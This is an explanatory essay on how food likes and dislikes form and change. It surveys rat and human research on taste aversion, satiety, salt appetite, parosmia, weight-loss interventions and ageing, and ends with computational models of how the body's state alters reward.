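A single exposure can make a food familiar enough to weaken a later aversion to it. In *"Learned Safety" as a Mechanism in Long-Delay Taste-Aversion Learning in Rats*, Kalat and Rozin (1973) let rats drink a protein solution once, seven times or not at all. They then offered it briefly to all the rats and, 30 minutes later, poisoned them by putting lithium chloride into their stomachs. In a later test, rats that had drunk the solution before the poisoning day drank more of it than rats for which it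 had been new. One earlier exposure protected them about as well as seven. In a similar experiment, one exposure three weeks before the poisoning protected rats about as well as one the day before.

Kalat and Rozin used this result to explain why aversions weaken as the gap between taste and illness grows. Rats that became ill six hours after drinking sugar water, for instance, acquired no significant aversion to it. Kalat and Rozin proposed that a rat gradually learns that a flavour is safe as the hours pass without harm. Fading memory would not explain the effect, because rats can still recognise a flavour after three weeks.

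The two explanations make opposite predictions about a rat that drinks a new solution four hours before the poison and again half an hour before. If the rat's memory of the solution fades, the second drink refreshes it, and the aversion should be at least as strong as in a rat that drank only half an hour before. If the rat has been learning that the solution is safe, its aversion should be weaker.

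Kalat and Rozin ran this test four times, twice with the protein solution, once with sugar, and once with salt at shorter intervals. In all four, the rats that drank twice acquired the weaker aversion. In the first experiment, they later drank a median of 7.5 ml. Rats that had tasted the solution only once, four hours before the poison, drank 5.75 ml, which was not significantly different. Rats poisoned a day after drinking drank 17 ml.

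This result also counts against the idea that an aftertaste lasts through the delay and becomes associated with the illness, since a rat that has just drunk the solution again should have at least as strong an aftertaste as one that drank it only once. Another learning theorist, Revusky, proposed that rats can learn over long delays because they taste few other things between a meal and an illness. Extra tastes during the delay do weaken the aversion, but so does the passage of time when the rat tastes nothing else. Domjan's day-old pups associated taste rather than texture with illness, but acquired no aversion if the lithium came 30 minutes after the taste. This is a further problem for Revusky, because it suggests that a tendency to associate illness only with tastes is not enough to explain how older rats learn over several hours.

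The hardest alternative to rule out is *latent inhibition*, in which an animal learns to ignore a stimulus that has had no consequence. A rat may have learned that a flavour means nothing, which would also make it slow to connect the flavour with illness later. Kalat and Rozin doubted that rats treat familiar tastes as meaningless, but admitted that the standard tests would be hard to apply to taste. Their experiments are good evidence that a rat learns something in the hours after first tasting a flavour, but not that it learns the flavour is safe.

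### How the brain connects a flavour with later illness

To learn an aversion to a new flavour, the brain must connect it with an illness that begins after the meal. Zimmerman, Bolkan and colleagues investigated this in mice in *A neural mechanism for learning from delayed postingestive feedback* (2025). The mice drank sweetened grape Kool-Aid, which was new to some of them and which others had already drunk on four days. Thirty minutes later, they received an injection of lithium chloride. Two days after the injection, the mice that had been new to the drink avoided it, while the others still preferred it to water.

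The researchers then recorded from individual neurons in the central amygdala, part of a brain region long associated with this kind of learning. A new flavour activated 34 percent of these neurons, compared with 17 percent for a familiar flavour and 11 percent for water. The neurons became much less active after the mice stopped drinking, so continuous firing could not explain how the brain linked the flavour to the later illness. When illness began, the neurons that had responded to the new flavour became active again.

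The illness signal reached the flavour neurons through *CGRP neurons*, a group of cells in the hindbrain. Activating CGRP neurons with light 30 minutes after a mouse drank produced an aversion without lithium. The flavour neurons that responded most to this stimulation also responded more strongly to the flavour days later. In mice without CGRP neurons, the flavour neurons responded more weakly to the flavour days later, and the mice learned less well.

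This does not explain how illness reactivates the right neurons. New flavours also increased the activity of PKA, for tens of seconds. PKA is an enzyme involved in making neurons more excitable. Zimmerman and colleagues suggest that this increase starts longer-lasting chemical changes, which leave the neurons ready to respond to illness. They presume that these changes last until the illness, but did not measure them for the whole delay. They also do not know how well the mechanism would distinguish one new flavour from others.

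The recordings are also relevant to learned safety. Once a flavour was familiar, the amygdala's response to it looked more like its response to plain water. That fits both explanations, because water is safe and also predicts nothing in particular. Another region, the lateral septum, responded strongly to familiar flavours. Artificially activating it while mice drank a new flavour prevented them from acquiring an aversion. This suggests that an active process protects familiar foods from becoming aversive, although natural activity in the region may not have the same effect.

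CGRP neurons may do more than signal illness. The preprint *Ingestion-activated CGRP neurons control learning but not satiety* (Jarvie, Ravi and colleagues, 2025) reports that 23 percent of these neurons became active while mice drank a liquid food. In a test with both the food and lithium, lithium activated 43 percent, and only 4 percent responded to both. Silencing CGRP neurons only while mice drank a new sweet solution stopped the mice from learning to avoid it. CGRP neurons therefore seem to contribute to learning both when the animal tastes the flavour and when it falls ill.

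Zimmerman and colleagues probably activated both kinds of CGRP neurons when they stimulated them with light, so some of the reactivation they recorded may have been caused by cells that normally respond to drinking. Those cells are unlikely to explain all of it, because lithium also reactivated the flavour neurons without artificial stimulation.

### Beyond food

The closest laboratory parallel to Descartes's child and the cat is an experiment in which rats received a shock after a flash of light. After a single pairing, they almost stopped drinking from a spout that produced the light, even five days later. In other experiments, Miller found that rats froze when they heard a noise that had preceded shock. A single coincidence can therefore create an aversion to something unrelated to food, at least in rats and over several days.

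The timing has to be much tighter, however. Day-old pups learned to avoid the feel of cardboard if the shock came while they were on it, but not if it came immediately after they left it or a minute later. Adult animals may learn over longer gaps, but Domjan reports that nobody has found learning over delays of four to six hours except in taste aversion. A child frightened by something might come to fear a cat that was present at the time, but he would be much less likely to fear one he had seen hours earlier.

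A lasting aversion is even less likely in Descartes's example of the roses. Bernstein describes rats that smelled almond before an injection of lithium, which causes nausea. After one pairing they showed no aversion to the odour, although rats that had tasted saccharin acquired a very strong one. If one pairing with nausea has so little effect on the response to a smell, one pairing with a headache probably won't have more. The child might still come to dislike roses after repeated pairings, or after being frightened while smelling them.

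There is less evidence that one coincidence can create a lasting attraction. Rats needed several sessions to learn to prefer a flavour paired with nutrients, and in evaluative conditioning the effect continued to grow over about 20 pairings. A difference between aversion and attraction would make sense if eating poison twice is more dangerous than missing one good meal, but the experiments used different procedures and did not compare aversion and attraction directly. Some attractions could still begin with a single event.

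### Stories about how a dislike began

Most people explain their dislikes from memory. In a 1974 survey that Bernstein cites, 38 percent of respondents said they had acquired at least one food aversion, usually after a stomach upset. Two later surveys of college students put the figure at 57 and 65 percent, and she suspects that students' first times getting drunk account for some of the difference. But someone who dislikes oysters may search his memory for a bad one, and people who were ill after a meal but still enjoyed the food have no aversion to report. Descartes's explanation is even harder to check, because he supposes that nobody remembers the event.

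People can also come to believe that a food once made them ill when it didn't. *Do you remember that time strawberry ice cream made you sick?* (Jarrett, 2005) describes how Daniel Bernstein and colleagues gave students questionnaires about their food preferences and experiences, and misled people into believing that strawberry ice cream had made them ill as children. Those people were less willing to eat it afterwards. According to Scientific American's *Remember Wrong to Eat Right*, the participants had all received the same false summary of their eating history.

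This shows that someone can sincerely trace a reluctance to eat a food to an illness that never occurred. It does not show that the ice cream had come to taste bad to them, since people can refuse a food they still like. Locke worried that people mistake acquired aversions for natural ones, but they can also make the opposite mistake and attribute a natural dislike to a bad meal they happen to remember. To tell whether an aversion was acquired, researchers need to observe the pairing of food and illness when it happens, as Ilene Bernstein did with Mapletoff, and compare people who experienced it with people who did not.

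## How do bodily changes alter what is pleasant?

A change in the body can make a stimulus more or less pleasant without any pairing with another stimulus. A warm shower is pleasant after coming in from the snow and unpleasant after a ten-kilometre run on a hot day, and neither reaction requires any new experience of showers. Many such changes last only minutes or hours. Others, such as those that follow an infection or a stomach operation, can last for years, and it is harder to say what has changed in these cases.

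### Warmth, cold and sugar

In 1971, the physiologist Michel Cabanac introduced the term *alliesthesia* for the way the body's internal state changes how pleasant a stimulus feels. In temperature experiments, volunteers who were too cold, too warm or at a normal temperature rated how pleasant they found a warm or cold stimulus on the skin. Cabanac (1991) reports that chilled people enjoyed moderate heat and disliked cold, while overheated people did the reverse. Core body temperature predicted the ratings. Volunteers felt strong pleasure while their core temperature was returning to normal, but were almost indifferent to both stimuli once it was normal.

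In similar experiments with sugar, volunteers rated a sweet solution, drank glucose syrup and then rated the solution as less pleasant than before. According to Bedard (1989), Cabanac and a colleague found that a dose of glucose reduced the pleasantness of glucose but not of salt. Many researchers have replicated the effect, though some have failed to find it under other conditions.

Sweetness probably tastes much the same after the syrup. Yaxley, Rolls and Sienkiewicz (1988), in *The responsiveness of neurons in the insular gustatory cortex*, recorded from single neurons in the first cortical area to receive taste signals, while monkeys consumed glucose or fruit juice until they wanted no more. Hunger did not affect the neurons' responses. In the orbitofrontal cortex, which processes taste at a later stage, responses to glucose fell to zero as monkeys had their fill of it. The monkeys' brains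 apparently kept registering the taste while their evaluation of it changed.

Cabanac also tested whether these ratings predict what people do. Volunteers in swimsuits and tennis shoes walked at 3 km an hour on a treadmill in a climate chamber. They rated the temperature and the exercise separately at each combination of five temperatures, from 5 to 25°C, and five slopes, from level to 24 percent. In other sessions the researchers fixed either the slope or the temperature and let the volunteers adjust the other. The volunteers chose steep slopes in the cold and level walking in the warmth. Their chosen combinations were close to those with the highest sum of the two ratings.

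Cabanac concludes that people compare needs as different as warmth and rest by how much pleasure each gives. The match between ratings and choices supports this conclusion, but it does not prove that pleasure caused the choices. Because climbing warms the body, being cold might cause both the ratings and the choice to climb.

Ratings may also fail to distinguish liking from wanting. In *Aversive viscerally referred states and thirst accompanying the sating of hunger motivation*, Booth, O'Leary and colleagues found that, for each of five foods, the amount people wanted correlated highly with how pleasant they said it was to eat. A volunteer who has just drunk a glass of syrup may rate the next sip as less pleasant because she doesn't want it.

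### Fullness, and tiring of one food

People who want no more pasta often still want dessert. After a meal of one food, that food's pleasantness falls more than that of other foods, an effect food scientists call *sensory-specific satiety*. It differs from alliesthesia caused by calories because it depends on which food the person just ate as well as on how much energy the body received.

In *Modulation of Taste Affect by Hunger, Caloric Satiety, and Sensory-Specific Satiety in the Rat*, Berridge (1991) filmed rats' faces to separate the effect of fullness from that of tiring of a particular taste. A pump delivered milk or sugar water into each rat's mouth until the rat had refused it twice in quick succession. A minute later, the rat received a little of the same liquid or of the other one. Filling up on either liquid reduced positive reactions to both. But reactions to sugar water fell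 further after sugar water than after milk, so the rats had tired of that taste as well as becoming full. Reactions to milk showed a slight trend of the same kind, but it was not statistically significant. The rats had taken about 30 ml in under half an hour, which Berridge compares to a person drinking seven litres, so extreme fullness may have hidden a subtler effect.

Neither kind of satiety made the rats gape or shake their heads more. They enjoyed the food less without finding it nasty. Berridge found the same in an experiment with 23 other rats, some of which tasted a bittersweet mixture that left room for disgust to increase. When a person rates food on a single scale from unpleasant to pleasant, a lower rating could mean either less pleasure or more disgust.

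Hunger had a weaker effect on liking than fullness did. After 48 hours without food, liking clearly increased only for the bittersweet mixture, and after 24 hours it did not change. A day without food may therefore make a rat want to eat without making food taste better. Similarly, *Hypothalamic Cooling Elicits Eating* reports that cooling the hypothalamus, a region that helps control both eating and body temperature, made rats eat but did not change their facial reactions to tastes.

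Dieting changes the body more slowly, and it seems to make sweet foods become unpleasant sooner. Frankham, Gosselin and Cabanac (2005), in *Diet induced weight loss accelerates onset of negative alliesthesia in obese women*, tested ten women before they began a commercial diet and again after three months. After fasting overnight, the women chose either caramels or a vanilla liquid meal. Every three minutes they ate a caramel or took a sip of the meal and rated how pleasant it was, stopping when it became unpleasant.

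The median time to stopping was 33 minutes before the diet and 24 minutes three months later, when the women had lost about 5 percent of their weight. Their highest ratings had not changed significantly, so sweetness was still pleasant at first, but the pleasure faded sooner. Earlier studies, by contrast, had found that sweetness stayed pleasant for longer in people below their usual weight. Frankham and colleagues suggest that this mild diet had lowered the weight that the women's bodies tended to maintain.

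This is a bold conclusion to draw from ten women and no comparison group, and the test is ambiguous because a woman who eats a dozen caramels both takes in sugar and tastes caramel twelve times. Pleasantness changed in much the same way for the three women who chose the drink as for the seven who chose caramels, although a 7-gram caramel contains several times as much energy as a 7-ml sip. If calories were the main cause, the caramels should have lost their appeal sooner. Tiring of one taste explains the similarity better, but three women are too few to settle the matter.

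### Why a rat short of salt drinks brine

Satiety removes a pleasure, whereas a shortage of sodium, the part of table salt that the body needs to maintain its fluids, can make something aversive attractive. Sodium is relatively scarce in nature, and many species seek it out when they run short. The hormone angiotensin II, which the body produces when its fluid volume falls, acts on the brain to increase both thirst and the appetite for salt.

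A rat with enough sodium prefers slightly salty water to plain water but rejects a strong salt solution, which a sodium-depleted rat drinks eagerly. Depletion also changes the rat's facial reactions, and both changes apply only to salt. According to Berridge, salt appetite both increases signs of pleasure and reduces signs of aversion, whereas hunger and fullness affect only signs of pleasure.

Salt may also taste different to a salt-depleted rat. *Salt Appetite Is Reduced by a Single Experience of Drinking Hypertonic Saline* (Greenwood, Greenwood and colleagues, 2014) cites earlier evidence that one of the main taste nerves responds less to salt during a shortage. The strong solution may then taste weaker, and rats like weak solutions even when they aren't short of salt. This could explain part of the change in liking, but a fainter taste is unlikely to make a rat search for salt.

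Verharen, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium*, measured the activity of dopamine neurons as the taste of salt becomes attractive. They gave six rats a gene that made these neurons glow when active, and recorded the light through a fibre in the brain. A five-second tone came before each liquid, which was sugar water three times out of four and a salt solution otherwise. The researchers tested each rat once in its normal state and once 24 hours after an injection of furosemide, a drug that makes the kidneys excrete sodium.

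In their normal state, the rats licked vigorously for sugar and stopped when salt arrived. The activity of their dopamine neurons rose with sugar and fell below its resting level with salt. When the rats were short of sodium, they licked for salt, and their dopamine response to salt became larger than their response to sugar.

The dopamine response seems to follow what the liquid is worth to the rat at that moment. More licking could by itself increase dopamine activity, but the results for sugar suggest that this isn't the whole explanation. The depleted rats licked for sugar as much as before, yet their dopamine response to it was somewhat smaller.

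Dopamine neurons register that salt has become good, but the change itself seems to arise elsewhere in the brain. When Verharen and colleagues temporarily silenced the nucleus accumbens, a main target of these neurons, salt-depleted rats began fewer bouts of licking for salt, but each bout was as long as before. The researchers take this to mean that the rats wanted salt less but liked it as much, although licking is a disputed measure of liking. The rats still licked the salt solution an average of 323 times in an hour, while licking for water almost stopped. Blocking dopamine receptors in the same region did not reduce salt drinking.

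The appetite for salt normally fades once the animal has replaced its sodium, so a rat that loves brine one day may refuse it two days later. The way its liking for salt depends on the state of its body has stayed the same.

### A day of salt water with effects five weeks later

A period of bodily need can also change the rule. For 24 hours, Greenwood and colleagues gave one group of rats nothing to drink but a 2 percent salt solution, which rats avoid when they have a choice. Other groups spent the same period with only a mild 0.9 percent solution, nothing to drink, very salty food with plain water, or their ordinary food and water. A week later, each rat could choose between mild salt water and plain water.

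Ordinary rats strongly preferred the mild salt water. Rats that had drunk the strong solution preferred plain water, and still did 35 days later. In a further experiment, such rats preferred even a 0.0125 percent solution less strongly than ordinary rats did, though it was more than a hundred times weaker than the one they had drunk. They liked sugar water as much as ever, but when it contained salt, they liked it less than other rats did.

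In the comparison groups, neither a day of dehydration nor eating a large amount of salt in food, with water available, was enough to change the rats' usual preference for salt. The preference changed only in rats that had a salty drink and no water. Drinking strong brine makes a thirsty animal thirstier, and the rats may have learned to associate the taste with increased thirst.

Greenwood and colleagues compare the effect to a conditioned taste aversion, which it closely resembles, but they measured only how much the rats drank. Like Grill's shocked rats, these rats may have still liked the taste but avoided it because of what had followed it. The researchers also found lasting changes in gene activity in the hypothalamus after salt drinking, but these also occurred after dehydration. Since dehydration did not change the rats' preference, changes common to both groups cannot explain the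 aversion by themselves.

Other experiments have produced a lasting change in the opposite direction. Rats that have run short of sodium several times drink more of a strong salt solution afterwards. An animal's response to a shortage, and the result of that response, may affect its later preferences as much as the shortage itself.

### Is it the body, or a lesson learned from nausea?

Pregnancy, surgery and many drugs can cause nausea. Someone who goes off fried food after an operation may find it less pleasant because her digestion has changed, or because she ate it once, felt sick and acquired an aversion. Even in Berridge's satiety experiment, rats showed strong disgust in two of 92 tests after he had fed them through a tube. Rats that had eaten voluntarily never showed it, so he suspected stomach distress.

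A direct effect of the body's state should be present at the first mouthful, extend to foods the person hasn't eaten since the state began, and fade when it ends. A learned aversion should be strongest for whatever the person ate before feeling ill, especially if that food was unfamiliar, and can last long after the nausea has gone.

A good test would therefore be to give people one unusual flavour before a treatment that makes them ill and another on a day when they feel well, in random order, and then compare how much they like each. Ilene Bernstein's ice cream experiment with chemotherapy patients was close to this design. Most research on longer-lasting bodily changes compares people before and after the change, so it cannot separate the two explanations.

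### Distorted smell after COVID-19

As people who lost their sense of smell after COVID-19 begin to recover it, some find that coffee or frying onions smell revolting. This distortion, called *parosmia*, can make ordinary meals hard to eat because most of what people call taste is smell.

In *Insights into the molecular triggers of parosmia based on gas chromatography olfactometry*, Parker, Kelly and Gane (2022) separated the aroma of coffee into its components and asked people with parosmia to sniff them one at a time. A few molecules caused most of the distorted smells. The most common trigger was 2-furanmethanethiol, which people with a normal sense of smell tend to describe as roasted or coffee-like. Many of the participants found it disgusting.

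Coffee now smells different to these people, which is enough to explain why they dislike it, even if it never made them ill. The way they evaluate smells in general may not have changed, since anyone would dislike coffee that smelled of sewage.

Loss of smell can last for years and go unnoticed. In *Olfactory Dysfunction After SARS-CoV-2 Infection in the RECOVER Adult Cohort*, Horwitz and colleagues (2025) gave a scratch-and-sniff identification test to several thousand American adults, on average almost two years after infection. Among infected people, 80 percent of those who had noticed a change in their sense of smell scored below normal, as did 66 percent of those who had not. However, around 60 percent of people with no known infection and no complaint also scored below normal, so the virus cannot be responsible for all the unnoticed losses. The test measures whether people can name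 an odour, and someone who does badly at that may still enjoy food as much as before.

Parosmia often fades as the sense of smell recovers, though not in everyone. Some of a person's dislike of coffee could remain after recovery, because a year of coffee smelling unpleasant may also have taught them to dislike it. If the distortion were the only cause, pleasure in coffee should return with its normal smell.

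### Pregnancy

Within a few weeks, pregnancy changes hormones, digestion and, for many women, how things smell. Nausea is also common in the early months, so it is especially hard to rule out learned aversions as the cause of a change in what women find pleasant.

In *Food cravings and aversions during pregnancy*, Bayley, Dye and colleagues (2002) asked 99 women when their nausea, aversions and cravings had begun. Just over half reported an aversion to some food. Among women who had both nausea and aversions, 60 percent said the two had started in the same week. The researchers found no such link between nausea and cravings.

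This fits the idea that women learn some of these aversions from nausea, and it suggests that cravings have a different origin. But the same hormonal change could cause nausea and make a food repellent at about the same time, without any learning. The women were also reporting from memory, and someone who remembers feeling sick in a certain week may date her dislike of coffee to the same week. To tell the explanations apart, researchers would need to record what women ate before each bout of nausea and see whether those foods became aversive more often than foods eaten at other times.

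### Obesity surgery

In a gastric bypass, the surgeon makes the stomach much smaller and connects it to a lower part of the intestine. Patients eat far less afterwards, and many say they no longer care for sweet or fatty food.

Tests of effort provide some support for what patients say. In *Gastric bypass surgery for obesity decreases the reward value of a sweet-fat stimulus as assessed in a progressive ratio task*, Miras and colleagues (2012) had patients click a computer mouse to earn small sweets, with each sweet requiring more clicks than the last. After surgery, patients gave up about 50 percent sooner. The operation did not reduce their effort for vegetables in the same way. The patients wanted sweets less, although some may have stopped clicking because they expected to feel unwell.

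The kinds of food patients chose at a real meal, however, changed little after surgery. Nielsen and colleagues (2017), in *Roux-en-Y Gastric Bypass and Sleeve Gastrectomy Does Not Affect Food Preferences When Assessed by an Ad libitum Buffet Meal*, invited 41 patients to a buffet before surgery and again six months later. They ate about half as much the second time, but the proportions of sweet, savoury, fatty and lean food hardly changed. Patients who say they have lost their taste for cake may be describing smaller portions, or giving an answer their dietitian would approve of. They may also choose healthier or less healthy food at a laboratory buffet than at home.

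Experiments with rats show that learning can contribute. In *Gastric bypass reduces fat intake and preference* (2011), le Roux and colleagues let rats taste saccharin and then put corn oil directly into their stomachs. Rats that had undergone a bypass came to avoid the saccharin, but rats that had undergone a sham operation did not. The oil never touched the tongue, so its taste could not have caused the aversion. The altered gut had made fat unpleasant to digest, and the rats connected this with the flavour that came before it. People who feel ill after rich meals could learn in the same way, and because surgeons rarely undo a bypass, such meals would keep reinforcing the aversion.

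### Semaglutide and related drugs

The gut releases the hormone GLP-1 after a meal. The drug semaglutide imitates GLP-1 but lasts much longer, and tirzepatide imitates both GLP-1 and a second gut hormone. People who take these drugs eat less and often say they no longer think about food all day.

In *Effects of once-weekly semaglutide on appetite, energy intake, control of eating, food preference and body weight in subjects with obesity*, Blundell and colleagues (2017) gave 30 people semaglutide for 12 weeks and a placebo for another 12, in random order. On semaglutide they ate 24 percent less over a day of unrestricted meals. They also had fewer cravings and a weaker preference for fatty foods. They rated their nausea similarly on the drug and the placebo, so they probably didn't eat less at those meals merely because they felt sick. An earlier bout of nausea could still have put them off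 particular foods.

Martin and colleagues (2025) found an even larger effect on intake in *Tirzepatide on ingestive behavior in adults with overweight or obesity*, a randomised trial with 114 participants. After three weeks, those on tirzepatide ate about 525 fewer kilocalories at lunch than those on a placebo. They also reported less hunger, fewer cravings and less temptation from food around them. These results concern intake and wanting, so they don't show whether the first bite of lunch tasted any worse. A person could enjoy it just as much and stop sooner.

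The clearest evidence that fullness can be separated from nausea comes from mice. Huang, Acosta and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociable hindbrain GLP1R circuits for satiety and aversion*, activated two neighbouring groups of brain cells that respond to GLP-1. Activating either group made mice eat less, but only one group also produced a strong aversion to a flavour paired with the activation. GLP-1 drugs still reduced eating when the researchers inhibited the aversion pathway. The drugs can therefore suppress eating in mice without nausea, though nausea may add to the effect in people who experience it.

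*Weight regain after cessation of medication for weight management* (West et al., 2026) combined 37 studies and found that people who stopped taking weight-loss drugs regained an average of 0.4 kg a month. If the drugs worked mainly by teaching people to dislike food, the weight loss should have lasted longer. The regain fits a direct effect on appetite that ends when the drug is stopped. But body weight is a crude guide to pleasure, because someone could regain all the weight and still be repelled by a dish that made him vomit in his first week of treatment.

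### Ageing

Ageing changes the senses slowly. In *Smell Identification Ability* (1984), Doty and colleagues tested 1,955 people and found a major loss of smell in more than half of those aged 65 to 80, and in more than three-quarters of those over 80. Food with less aroma may give less pleasure, but people who lose their sense of smell over decades may not notice the change, and they can add salt or choose stronger flavours.

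Older people also seem to tire less of a particular food. In *Effects of age on sensory-specific satiety*, Rolls and McDermott (1991) had people from four age groups rate several foods, eat yoghurt and rate the foods again. Compared with the uneaten foods, the yoghurt became much less appealing to adolescents but only slightly less appealing to people over 65. Older people may therefore keep enjoying the same supper every night, with less of the boredom that leads younger people to vary their diet.

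Both studies compared people of different ages at one time, so some of the differences could reflect the eating habits each generation grew up with. People who lose their sense of smell in old age seldom recover it completely, but medicines, infections or poor teeth, rather than age, can also make food less enjoyable. Some of the pleasure may come back when a doctor changes a prescription.

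## Can a learned dislike reverse without new experience?

When a rat short of sodium drinks brine it used to find disgusting, it can taste that the brine is now good. Its reaction to a cue for brine, such as a lever that has always appeared just before a disgusting mouthful, is harder to predict. The rat might avoid the lever until it has tasted the brine while short of sodium, or it might approach the lever straight away. Two well-known sets of experiments suggest opposite answers.

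### A cue for disgusting salt water

Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, trained 12 rats with a 9 percent salt solution, about three times as salty as seawater. Rats seldom drink anything so strong, so the researchers delivered it through a tube into the mouth. Just before each delivery, a metal lever slid out of the wall and a sound played. A lever on the opposite wall and a different sound came before sugar water, and a third lever predicted nothing. Pressing the levers did not change what the rats received.

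The rats soon learned to approach and nibble the sugar lever. They turned away from the salt lever and sometimes pressed themselves against the far wall. After at least 50 pairings, the researchers injected the rats with two drugs that together imitate a severe shortage of sodium, a state the rats had never been in. The next day the researchers presented the levers again, without the liquids.

The rats approached the salt lever the first time it appeared, and within seconds they were sniffing, grasping and nibbling it. They pressed it more than ten times as often as on any earlier day, even though the strong salt solution had always tasted disgusting to them up to that point.

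The rats approached the sugar lever no more than before and went on ignoring the third lever, which predicted nothing. This suggests that the drugs had not simply made them more inclined to chew levers. Robinson and Berridge acknowledge that experience with the sugar lever may have helped the rats to treat a metal lever as attractive, but that would not explain why the salt lever became attractive and the third lever did not.

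Liking seems to have changed along with wanting. Towards the end of the lever's appearance, more than 80 percent of the rats made the tongue and paw movements that normally follow a pleasant taste. When the researchers then delivered the brine, these movements were six times as frequent as with the lever alone. Tasting the brine did not make the rats approach the lever more eagerly, so the lever had apparently become fully attractive before they tasted it.

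Five days later, after the rats had replaced their sodium, the researchers presented the lever alone. It had become partly repulsive again, although the rats had last tasted the brine on the day they enjoyed it. This is weaker evidence than the original reversal, because the rats had plenty of earlier experience of the brine tasting bad when they had enough sodium. Before the original reversal, they had never tasted it while short of sodium.

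Other experiments have found similar effects. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* describes one in which a tone came before strong salt water. In salt-depleted rats, neurons in the ventral pallidum fired at least as vigorously to this tone as to a tone that signaled sugar, even before the rats had tasted salt while depleted. Rats cannot approach and nibble a tone, so the firing was not a by-product of approaching the cue. Salt-depleted rats have also drunk bitter or sour solutions that researchers had previously mixed with salt, even though the solutions no longer contained any.

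### A drink that thirsty rats did not work for

The psychologists Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine found that rats did not adjust to a new bodily need in this way when they had to work for the outcome. Steven Byrnes describes their classic design in *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment*. Hungry rats could press a lever for sugar water or pull a chain for food pellets. The researchers then tested them when they were thirsty but no longer hungry, with the lever and chain disconnected. Thirst should have made the sugar water more attractive than the pellets, yet the rats pressed the lever no more often than they pulled the chain.

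In another experiment, rats first received sugar water and pellets from time to time in a cage with no lever or chain. Some rats were hungry during these sessions and others were thirsty. All the rats then learned to use the lever and chain while hungry and took the test while thirsty. Those that had drunk sugar water while thirsty pressed the lever much more than they pulled the chain. Those that had drunk it only while hungry showed no such preference.

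Both groups were familiar with sugar water, so familiarity alone cannot explain the difference. The rats received no sugar water during the test, so they could not have learned about it then. They seem to have been willing to work for sugar water when thirsty only after learning how good it was in that state. Psychologists call this *incentive learning*.

Shipley and Colwill reported in 1996 that their rats adjusted without such experience, but they had used more dilute sugar water. Dickinson and Balleine then got the same result with a dilute solution. They suggested that weak sugar water tastes to a rat much like plain water, which every laboratory rat has drunk when thirsty. If so, the rats had already learned what they needed to know before the experiment began.

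Byrnes considers a similar explanation for the Dead Sea rats, that they may once have been slightly short of salt and eaten slightly salty food. He thinks this probably didn't happen, and the rats would have had to generalize a long way, from faintly salty food to a solution that had disgusted them dozens of times. Still, experimenters can control what a rat experiences in the laboratory more easily than they can establish everything it has learned since birth.

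A learned aversion can also fail to affect what a rat works for. In another experiment by Dickinson and Balleine, rats learned to press a lever for sugar water and then acquired a taste aversion to it. They kept pressing the lever unless they had tasted the sugar water again after acquiring the aversion, in which case they pressed very little.

### Why a record of past rewards is not enough

The simple learning rule introduced with the blue lamp can explain why rats come to avoid the salt lever, but not why they suddenly approach it. Suppose training has given the lever a value of −1. When the lever first appears after the injection, the rat has received no new reward or punishment, so the value is still −1 and the rule predicts that the rat will stay away.

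If the lever were presented repeatedly without any liquid, with a learning rate of one half and a reward of 0, its value would rise to −0.5, then −0.25, then −0.125. The rat would gradually become indifferent to the lever but would never want it. Under this rule, the value can become positive only after a positive reward, and the rats had not received one from salt.

Dayan and Berridge (2014), in *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning*, trace the problem to the fact that a *model-free* learner stores how good or bad outcomes were, but not what they were. A lever that predicts brine and a lever that predicts a shock might both have a value of −1. A shortage of salt should make only the brine lever attractive, but the value −1 does not indicate which lever that is. The rat must have remembered that this lever came before something salty.

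A *model-based* learner remembers what follows what, and can use this to predict the consequences of a cue or an action. But if it looks up the value of each consequence in memory, it would still expect strong salt to be unpleasant, because all the rats' memories of it were unpleasant. The rats somehow had to combine the expected taste with the current state of their bodies to arrive at a value they had never experienced.

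### Adding the state of the body

Jun Zhang, Berridge and colleagues proposed a simple way to do this in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*. They represent the state of the body by a positive number, κ (the Greek letter kappa). It equals 1 if the animal is in the same state as during training, rises above 1 when an appetite grows, and falls below 1 when the animal has had its fill. There are two versions of the rule. In both, r is the learned value of the outcome that the cue predicts:

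- multiplying: wanting = κ × r
- adding: wanting = r + log κ

Multiplication works well for a cue that predicts food. If r is 1, hunger might double the animal's wanting to 2, and a full stomach might reduce it to 0.2. But multiplication cannot make a cue for brine attractive, because r is negative for that cue, and multiplying it by a positive κ gives another negative number. A strong appetite for salt means a high κ, so it would make the cue even more aversive.

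In the researchers' simulations, the value of a cue for intense salt falls towards −1.3 during training. If it has reached −1.25, the two versions give these results (using natural logarithms):

| κ | Multiplying | Adding |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.13 | −3.55 |
| 1 | −1.25 | −1.25 |
| 2 | −2.50 | −0.56 |
| 5 | −6.25 | +0.36 |

If appetite is added to the stored value, a moderate appetite makes the cue less repulsive and a strong one makes it attractive. This requires no new learning, and the stored value stays at −1.25. When the appetite passes and κ returns to 1, the cue becomes repulsive again, as it partly did for the rats.

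Multiplication could reverse the sign if κ were allowed to be negative, but it would also reverse the order of preference. Suppose three salt solutions have values of −1, −2 and −3. Multiplying by −1 gives 1, 2 and 3, so the most disgusting solution becomes the best. Adding 4 instead gives 3, 2 and 1, so the mildest solution remains the best. Zhang and colleagues consider addition more realistic because the most liked item in a group often stays ahead of the others when the whole group becomes more or less pleasant.

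The model describes the reversal better than it explains it. Nobody measured κ in the rats independently of their behaviour, and a large enough κ can make any disliked cue attractive. Zhang and colleagues also assume a separate κ for each appetite, so that a shortage of salt affects the salt lever but not the sugar lever. To apply the right κ, the brain must already have linked each lever to a particular taste, and the model does not show how. Dayan and Berridge make much the same criticism, although Berridge helped devise the model.

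### Reward as a return to balance

In the theory of *homeostatic reinforcement learning*, which Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin developed, the sign of the reward follows from what the body needs. The body has a *set point*, a level of salt or some other quantity that it tends to maintain. An outcome is rewarding if it brings the body closer to the set point and punishing if it takes the body further away:

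reward = distance from the set point before − distance after

Suppose the set point for salt is 10 and a drink contains 3 units of salt. If the animal's level is 6, the drink raises it to 9. The distance from the set point shrinks from 4 to 1, so the reward is +3. If the level is already 10, the drink raises it to 13. The distance grows from 0 to 3, so the reward is −3. If the level is 9, the drink overshoots to 12. The distance grows from 1 to 2, so the reward is −1.

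The same drink can therefore be good or bad under the same rule. An animal usually reacts to salt before its body has absorbed much of it, so the brain would have to use the taste to estimate how much sodium the body will absorb. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* uses the theory to model how the taste of sodium and the need for it interact.

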